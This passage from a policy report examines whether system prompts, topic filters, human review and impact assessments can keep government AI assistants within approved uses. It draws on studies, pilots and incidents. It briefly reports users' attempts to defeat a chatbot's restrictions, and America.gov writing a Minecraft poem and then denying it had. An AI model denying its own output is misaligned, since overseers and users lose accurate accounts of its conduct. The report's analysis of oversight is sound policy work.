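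The experiment is still a useful warning about testing. An agency that had tried only the preventive questions would have recorded perfect compliance, yet the rule failed when the stakes were higher, even though the subject and instructions were the same.

### What 287 papers claim about system prompts

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance*, reviewed what researchers and governments expect system prompts to achieve. They selected 287 papers from 923 database records for 2022 to 2025, keeping those that made a distinct claim about system-level instructions, meaning standing instructions that persist across conversations or take priority over others. They sorted the claims into eight goals, six about the AI system's behaviour and two about the prompt as a document.

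| Goal | Claims in favour | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe outputs | A model may not act on the values in its prompt |
| Accessibility | People can change a model's behaviour by editing plain language | They often can't predict what an edit will do |
| Adaptability | Instructions can fit a model to a role, subject or policy | Models apply some rules more than others and lose track of them in long contexts |
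| Performance | Specific instructions can make answers more accurate | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions by priority can keep behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow lower-priority instructions more reliably |
| Security | Defensive instructions can block many malicious inputs | Prompts may expose sensitive details if they leak |
| Implementation | Repeated trial and revision produces better prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
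| Auditability | Good records let reviewers trace a prompt's role in decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to establish which version was in use |

Whether instructions can hold a model to one approved use depends mostly on how consistently the model follows them. Some papers report that ranking instructions in a clear order of priority keeps behaviour consistent across subjects and over long conversations. Others find that models are only moderately accurate when instructions conflict, that instructions have less effect as a conversation goes on, and that changing the order of the same instructions changes the output. These findings can both be true because the papers tested different models and tasks. But an agency can't tell from the text of its system prompt which findings apply to its system.

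Neumann and colleagues found only eight policy documents that deal substantively with system prompts. The UK's Data and AI Ethics Framework calls for teams to document these prompts, and Singapore's Starter Kit proposes testing their effects. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, evaluators get the system prompt as part of a model's specification, but the code doesn't require a log of later changes. Under US procurement rules, disclosing the prompt is one way for suppliers to show compliance.

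The review warns that such rules can create a "false sense of control". Officials can read a system prompt, so they may take its wording as evidence of what the system does. A supplier could satisfy a disclosure rule with a well-drafted prompt that has little effect. The model's developer, the company that built the product and the agency may also each add instructions, perhaps without any of them seeing all of the others' text. Neumann and colleagues therefore want governments to pair disclosure with tests of behaviour and a record of each version.

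The review lists claims without assessing the strength of the evidence for each, so it can't be used to estimate how often system prompts fail. It also argues that better models cannot remove the problem, because a prompt's text is never evidence of how a system behaves. This is a good reason not to approve a system by reading its instructions, but it applies less to an agency that has measured both error rates for its own prompt and model, and measures them again when either changes.

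### Chatbots that answer only from official guidance

GOV.UK Chat shows what a public body can achieve by combining several restrictions. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and an October 2025 transparency record from DSIT, the department it belongs to, describe the main steps:

1. The software rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number.
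2. A language model classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that guidance can answer, and chooses from a fixed set of response strategies.
3. If guidance can answer it, the system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages.
4. The model writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages. The version in the record ran on Claude Sonnet 4.
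5. Another model checks the answer, including whether it gives advice, before the user sees it.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the first pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions, so the team had the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. After that change, it still left 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. Users also made 508 deliberate attempts to defeat the restrictions. The Government Digital Service says all of them failed, but DSIT acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

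The results don't include the share of ordinary off-topic questions that the chatbot answered. Without that figure, outsiders can see the drawbacks of the restrictions but can't tell how well the restrictions keep the chatbot on topic. The government was confident enough to release the chatbot in its GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) calls it an "experimental AI tool".

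In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built on the 2,300 or so service pages of Portugal's government portal, gov.pt. The chatbot first compares each question with the titles of relevant pages and declines to answer if none fits. It wrongly rejected 6% of 252 legitimate questions. It correctly rejected 86% of 42 questions outside its scope, which ranged from codfish recipes to how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading, and let about six through.

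The researchers also asked their own chatbot and the portal's official assistant 61 questions that a public body should never answer, such as requests for dirty jokes. Their chatbot declined 60 and the official assistant declined all 61. The score was higher, probably because such questions are easier to recognise than a plausible request for a service that doesn't exist.

#### A launch in September 2026

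Recent models can still stray from their approved use in public. The US government launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026, with Google as its technology partner. *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (The News International, 2026) says the chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources. Within a day, *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reported that it would write a new version of the poem that closes the video game Minecraft, then deny having done so.

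The poem shows that access to official sources had not confined the chatbot to questions about federal services. It harmed nobody, and a single example can't be used to estimate the error rate.

The chatbot's scope also shifted within days. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including some about the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions but kept debunking other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Whatever the cause, a launch-day test of its scope would have been out of date by the end of the week.

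### On-topic requests with different consequences

Even a perfect topic filter would not have protected the council's claimants, because the official's question was on a permitted topic. It was about benefit claimants and drew on the case notes that the council had approved for the assistant.

The council could instead define the boundary by task, so that the filter accepts summaries and rejects lists of suspects. That would block the official's original question. But the official could ask for a summary of each claimant's case that highlights any inconsistencies in their account. The filter would accept this as a summary, and the result could start a fraud investigation as easily as a list of suspects could. A filter strict enough to block it might also stop a housing officer from learning that two letters give different move-in dates.

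The consequences of a model's answer depend on what someone does with it, which may not be clear from the request. An official could collect ordinary summaries, made with a button and a fixed prompt, and use them to decide whom to investigate, even though the restriction worked as designed.

Limits on data are more dependable here because they don't rely on a model to interpret a request. Nobody can get a list of suspected fraudsters from GOV.UK Chat's documents, because the tool searches published guidance and has no claimants' files. The council's assistant needs case notes, but the council could limit it to one household's file at a time. The official could then no longer use it to pick suspects from the whole caseload, but could still ask whether a particular claimant seemed to be lying.

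## Can a human reviewer catch errors across many different tasks?

The person who asks a general-purpose assistant a question usually also has to judge the answer, as when the council's official asks whether a claimant seems to be lying.

Governments rely heavily on human review. OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and the UK Government tells staff to verify what tools such as Copilot produce. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which can be high for one task and low for another, even when the same person uses the same assistant for both.

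### What a reviewer needs

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found seven that asked for "meaningful" oversight. None defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

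For everyday work with a language model, these requirements amount to five practical conditions. The table shows how they apply to a housing officer at the invented council.

| What the reviewer needs | Checking a summary of case notes | Checking an answer about fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | The officer reads case notes every day | The officer may never have investigated a fraud |
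| Evidence to compare with the answer | The notes | Bank records and interviews that the officer doesn't have |
| Time | A few minutes | Hours or days |
| Authority to overrule | Can edit or delete the summary | Can ignore the answer |
| A reason to expect errors | Has seen the assistant leave things out | Has mostly seen it write good summaries |

Only the officer's authority to overrule the system carries over from one task to another. An assistant may even leave people freer to disagree than older systems did. Staff can delete a paragraph that Copilot drafted without permission, whereas Green notes that some agencies made staff justify any departure from an algorithm's score in writing and get a supervisor's approval.

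A reviewer's knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than experts do, and that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions with only about 20 participants, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a higher level of training strongly protected radiologists against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for human review of general-purpose assistants, because people often ask them for help with things they don't know how to do.

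The reviewer is often also the person who wrote the prompt. An official who asks which claimants are lying has already assumed that some are, and will find a list more convincing if it includes someone they already doubted. No one else sees the question or the answer unless the official shares it. Leaders at Veterans Affairs similarly relied on each user's responsibility, but users may have no way to notice an error they are responsible for.

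### How many errors get past the reviewer

The following figures are invented. Suppose the council's assistant makes a serious error in 2% of its summaries, and staff catch and correct 80% of those errors. If e is the assistant's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the error rate after checking is:

e × (1 − c)

For the summaries, that is 2% × 20% = 0.4%, or 4 in every 1,000.

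Staff then start using the assistant for a new task. It gets 10% of the answers wrong, and staff catch only 30% of the errors, so 7% of answers are still wrong after checking (10% × 70%). The assistant's error rate is five times as high as before, but the rate after checking is 17.5 times as high because reviewers also miss 70% of the errors instead of 20%. To bring the rate after checking back down to 0.4%, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the errors.

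The two rates don't necessarily worsen together. A model may be bad at adding up columns of figures, for example, but anyone with a calculator can check the totals. However, a task outside the official's field will often also be one on which nobody has tested the model, so the council could lose the protection of both testing and human review.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct answers. If staff wrongly change 1% of the accurate summaries, the overall error rate rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. A full evaluation of oversight therefore has to count the correct answers that reviewers overrule as well as the errors they miss.

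Few agencies are likely to know these figures for their own staff. The council could estimate c by planting known errors in a sample of summaries and counting how many of the errors staff find, but the result would apply only to summaries.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks reviewers catch far fewer errors than governments assume. Of the 41 documents in the survey, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for meaningful oversight. Green first objects that little evidence supported any of these approaches.

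A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because approving every output without reading it counts as human involvement. Green argues that giving officials discretion to overrule an algorithm is little better, because people are bad at judging when it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help either, since some studies found that they made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

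The second objection is that promising human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries about its accuracy still apply if it is. Blame for errors also moves from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

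Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. These requirements would be hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because evidence that staff can check summaries is only weak evidence that they can check accusations of fraud.

#### Answers to Green

Green's own article contains some of the best counter-evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a screening tool. Experiments have also found that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and says how much is an open question, but doubts that it could remove the problem. Agencies usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask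 the same staff to judge the predictions.

That argument fits risk scores better than much of what language models do. Nobody can check on the day of a hearing whether a defendant will reoffend, but a housing officer can check whether a summary gives the right move-in date. For tasks like summarizing, checking the work is easier than doing it. The question about fraud is closer to Green's examples, because the officer can't look up the answer.

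Another defence of human oversight rests on values rather than on how many errors people catch. *Better together* (2025) treats human involvement as a normative and political choice, which societies may still make for reasons such as fairness even if machines could do the overseeing. This is a good reason for an official to answer for a decision about someone's benefits, but it doesn't assure the claimant that the official will notice a mistake.

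The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Awareness alone may not achieve much, though. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### Professionals who overruled both fair and unfair advice

The largest experiment on oversight and discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They then used the results to train prediction models. A "generic" version used applicants'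 gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" version ignored both.

The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which of each pair to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, while others used either the fair system or the generic one. All earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The researchers showed those using a system what it favoured, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

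The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

The systems' advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals working alone favoured women, those advised by the fair system showed no gender bias, and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove nationality bias.

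The participants constantly overruled the system, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, and not as automation bias. This is worse for oversight than simple deference would have been, because an auditor who counted the disagreements would have thought the oversight was working, even though the participants did not cancel out the discrimination they had been warned about. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

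Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a reason. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. The five conditions above assume that everyone agrees on what an error is, but these professionals may not have regarded a profitable but discriminatory choice as an error.

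The systems were small statistical models that graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic contributed to the grade. A language model's explanation is written in prose and may omit a characteristic that influenced the answer. Reviewers would probably find discrimination harder to spot in a language model's answers, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

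Most randomised trials of people checking language-model advice have involved doctors, who are well placed to catch errors because they know the subject and have the authority to disagree.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to look at suggestions from GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half got the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

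Doctors who had the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those who had suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The errors were in three of the six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

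The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Some of the gap may come from the help that the first group got from correct suggestions, because even a doctor who spotted every planted error would have had to work out those three diagnoses alone.

An earlier experiment shows how much people can miss once an AI system has earned their trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, and an error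 rate of 12 in 40 is high. But office workers go through a similar sequence when they try an assistant on easy work, find that it does well and move on to harder questions.

#### Would the doctors have been wrong anyway?

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. In a randomly selected part of the consultations, the researchers hid its suggestions from the doctor.

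When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. So most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the assistant, because the cases were hard and the doctors and the model made similar mistakes. The remaining 17 points could be due to over-reliance, but with so few consultations the difference was not statistically significant.

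Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the product.

Shared mistakes seriously limit oversight even when the reviewer doesn't defer to the model. A reviewer who would have made the same error won't catch it by being more vigilant.

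#### Does the reviewer improve on the model?

Several trials compared doctors using a language model with the model working alone. In the ones that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, the combination did not clearly win:

- Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well.
- In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. They did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.
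- Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 clinicians who used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, and again there was no clear advantage over the AI alone.

If the doctors had caught the model's errors without adding new ones, doctors and model together would have done better than the model alone. These results suggest that doctors also rejected a fair number of correct answers, though the trials could have missed a real advantage. The trials used written cases with known answers, whereas in a real clinic a doctor can notice things about a patient that aren't in the prompt.

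### What made checking work

Checking did work in some studies. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answers.

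The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, but this depended greatly on whether the doctor thought the cited sources supported the model.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
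|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, model was right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor was right, model was wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations are the usual solution to the problem of evidence, and the right-hand column shows why. Doctors who checked the sources and found no support nearly always kept their correct answer. In the left-hand column, checking misled them because a source can seem to support a wrong answer. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign citation quality, so the cases with misleading sources may also have been harder. The gap between 35% and 92% is still too large to dismiss.

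These doctors had most of what a reviewer needs. They worked in their own field, had the sources in front of them and had already committed to an answer. The study had no group that skipped answering first, so it can't show how much that step contributed.

#### Warnings about particular answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues meant to show doctors when to doubt an AI's advice. As in the Pakistani trial, doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice, here from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers produced each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families.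 Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is one of the few aids that could apply to tasks nobody had planned for, since other models can rate an answer about fraud as easily as one about a fever. But it may work less well in practice than it did in the study, because the researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, and there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. When a model makes an error by itself, other models may make the same one and give the answer a green light. The benchmark figure couldn't be used for unplanned tasks, because an agency has no such figure for a task it hasn't tested.

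#### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two forms did not significantly improve accuracy.

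Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw only its answer. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. However, the benefit persisted in an analysis that accounted for whether the model was right.

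The ranked list did the most harm. Radiologists who saw it repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. An agency would find it hard to control the format of a general-purpose assistant's answers, because users can ask for any format they like.

#### A fixed task and a real clinic

Reviewers have an easier job with a purpose-built tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without a model designed for lung pathology. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's incorrect one. The model was seldom wrong and the specialists were doing their usual work, so there were few errors to catch and the specialists adopted few of them.

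Doctors may also copy less in real clinics than experiments suggest. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison didn't assess whether the chatbot's advice was right, so it can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

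Most of the methods that helped also take time. Spanish doctors' consultations were 10.7% longer with the assistant. An official who had to write a summary before reading the assistant's version would save no time. Agencies could therefore reasonably ask for this only where a mistake would be serious, and they would need a way to identify those requests.

### A football match that never took place

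In January 2026, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, described a failure of review in a letter to the home secretary. The letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), gave his preliminary views on how West Midlands Police had prepared for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025.

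The force advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which considers the safety of public events. On 16 October, after a spoken police briefing, the group advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to Maccabi fans. The decision drew heavy public criticism. The group's chair then asked the police to put their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October, where the group would consider the matter afresh.

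The written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the error came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination".

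The group first saw the false match in a report that came after its original decision, so the match can't have been a reason for excluding the fans on 16 October. But Cooke thinks the commanders would already have had the inaccuracies in the force's written material in mind when they chose their recommendation.

The report also contained errors that Cooke does not attribute to AI. It stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, while the force's own records had about 2,000 and Dutch police told inspectors 1,200. It also stated that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, but according to Dutch police, the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment and that its written account overstated Maccabi fans' role in the disorder.

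Human reviewers missed the false match, although the setting seemed well suited to review. Officers involved in policing football could have checked the fixture in minutes, and the most senior level of the force approved the report. But the match fitted the case the force was already making, and if senior officers believed that nobody had used AI, they also had no reason to look for an invented fact.

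A review by the force's intelligence staff might have caught the false match, and it would at least have involved people who hadn't written the report. But not all of the material had gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that the force had therefore not validated all the material it relied on. A general-purpose assistant makes such a check easier to miss, because any officer can use it to produce something that reads like a finding without asking the intelligence team.

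The case is poor evidence of how often people miss AI errors, because the same reviewers let through several mistakes that may have had nothing to do with AI. But it shows that a senior official's approval is weak protection against errors when the official shares the author's assumptions and doesn't know where the facts came from.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong, even though the officers knew a machine had produced it. The city's police chief later admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The technology companies blamed the officers, the chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

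## Can an impact assessment cover uses that are not yet known?

A reviewer judges each answer after the model has written it, but an agency does an impact assessment earlier, to work out whom a use could harm and how badly, and to choose tests and checks to match. The agency can't do this until someone has described the use, and most uses of a general-purpose assistant don't exist yet at the time of the assessment.

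### How Canada's questionnaire turns a use into duties

Canada has the most mechanical method. A federal department planning a system that will make or support administrative decisions answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps it is taking to reduce the risk. In May 2026, the Government of Canada listed these maximum scores for the risk questions:

| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
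|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | How it works and whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
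| Data | Personal information, sources, quality, security | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The department works out the impact level in three steps:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the mitigation points, of which there are at most 77. If it has at least 80% of them (62 points), it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
3. It expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum. Level 1 runs up to 25%, level 2 to 50%, level 3 to 75% and level 4 to 100%.

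Suppose a project has a raw score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at level 3. If it has 62 mitigation points, the mitigation credit lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which puts it at level 2. With 61 points, it would stay at level 3.

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties, such as peer review, depend on the level. Under the 2023 text of the Canadian directive, a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The system also needs approval from the head of the department at level 3, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at level 4.

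Neighbouring levels can differ a lot. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a system that helps organise work on claims 30 points under an earlier version of the scoring. This put the system at level 1, so it needed no peer review and no notice to clients. Canada's public works and procurement department (PSPC) put a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at level 2 in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*.

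Impact assessment works best when a tool has a single use. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* covers a tool that summarises the medical and service records in applications for disability benefits and links to the original documents. The department could say which decision the tool supports, who the applicants are and which records it reads.

### The same assistant, scored twice

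Canada's rules wouldn't apply to the hypothetical council, but the council could still use the questionnaire. The table applies some of the questionnaire's questions to the two uses of the assistant, with wording shortened from *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Question | Summarising case notes | Choosing whom to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No | Yes |
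| What kind of decision does the system support? | Social assistance | Social assistance, possibly law enforcement |
| Does its task require judgement or discretion? | Arguably not | Yes |
| Does it do something that no person does now? | No | Yes, if nobody screens the whole caseload |
| Are the effects reversible? | Likely, because staff can go back to the notes | Difficult, if a claimant loses their home |
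| How long could the effects last? | Briefly | Months or years |
| How large are the effects on rights and freedoms? | Little or none | High |
| How large are the effects on economic interests? | Little or none | High |
| What if the system wrongly includes or overlooks someone? | Moderate impact | High impact |

These answers are judgements, and another assessor might disagree with some. All nine change because an official typed a different sentence, while the answers about the software stay the same: a private company built it, the council bought it off the shelf, and its outputs are hard to explain.

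Questions about the system and the algorithm supply at most 32 of the 169 points. The Government of Canada's earlier version gave them at most 6 of 126, so the technology now counts for more, but most of the score still depends on the use. Questions about the decision and its impact are worth up to 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, and each level spans about 25%. Using the assistant for suspects instead of summaries could therefore move it up one level or, in an extreme case, two.

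The council might instead try to score the assistant for any use staff might make of it. But the council wouldn't know what decisions the assistant would support or how long the effects would last. The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On questions about risk, that option indicates the least risk, so the assistant would look safer the less the council knew about its future uses.

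That instruction may make sense for an occasional gap in a well-defined project, but it gives a perverse result for a general-purpose tool. The council could instead answer the questions based on the worst plausible use, but then nearly every assistant would be rated at a high level, even in an office that only uses it to reword emails.

One open-ended question does deal with redirection, requiring the department to describe how it will keep the system "confined to addressing the client needs identified". The council could answer convincingly for a tool with only a "Summarise" button, but for a chat assistant it could offer only instructions to staff or a filter, and it would have to know how often the filter fails.

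### What a US assessment must contain

OMB has no points or levels. An agency with a high-impact use must write an assessment with at least seven parts. Four cover reassessment, costs, independent review and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. The other three ask about the use itself:

- Purpose and benefit. The agency compares the AI with its existing process, using metrics or qualitative analysis.
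- Data and model capability. It summarises the data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation, and says whether they suit the purpose. Where relevant, it describes what the data contain about groups protected by discrimination law.
- Potential impacts. It considers the effects on people's rights and privacy, both of using the AI and of not using it, and how it plans to reduce any harm.

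Any agency that buys a language model will find the data summary difficult to write, because suppliers rarely publish more than an outline of their training data. The agency can describe the data its own staff will supply, but only for the tasks it knows about. The account of potential impacts is also limited to known tasks. An agency assessing a summarising tool, for example, has no reason to consider how a false accusation of fraud would affect someone.

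OMB requires agencies to reassess a system after a significant modification. A change in the system's purpose, or in the context or scope of its use, counts as significant if it makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected.

The fraud question would seem to meet this definition if the official who asked it worked for a US agency. An assessment of how often summaries omit facts would mislead anyone who relied on it to judge a list of suspects.

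The duty to reassess could still fail to apply in two ways. If the agency had decided that summarising was not high-impact, it would have no assessment to redo, and would first have to recognise the fraud question as a new use. Also, OMB's passage on reassessment refers to significant modifications "to an underlying AI system", and a prompt does not change that system. An agency could use this wording as an excuse not to reassess, but its argument would be weak if it relied on the phrase alone, because the definition is broader.

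### Who would notice a typed sentence?

The official knows what they typed, but may not see it as a new use. A colleague who receives the list of names may not know that an assistant wrote it, and the claimants would know nothing about the request. The supplier's computers process every prompt, but the supplier doesn't know which uses the agency approved, and many agencies forbid it to look at the content. An administrator could find the question in the logs, among thousands of other requests.

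OMB wants high-impact uses monitored for changes in context, but it doesn't say who should look for those changes. The official using the assistant is therefore the only person sure to have the facts at the time. An agency's best option may be to give staff a short list of purposes, such as deciding whom to investigate, for which they must ask before using the assistant. This would work only if staff remember the list and realise that their question falls under it.

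US agencies also carry out privacy impact assessments, which might catch the change. A 2002 law requires one before an agency develops or buys an information system that handles identifiable personal information. The law therefore ties the privacy assessment to the system, whereas OMB requires its AI assessment for a high-impact use. The fraud question can go unassessed because the agency has already assessed the system and hasn't yet recognised the use.

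GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined whether OMB's guidance gives agencies enough help with privacy. GAO held a three-day discussion with 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address ten of these in its guidance, but found that it had fully addressed only two, which concerned staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections in place.

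OMB also hadn't specified the known types of privacy risk that agencies should consider. One such risk, according to the experts, is that AI may reveal sensitive information from raw data. An agency that has to identify the risks itself is more likely to miss one like this, particularly when it can't list the tool's uses. GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance or help agencies share information. OMB did not comment on the draft.

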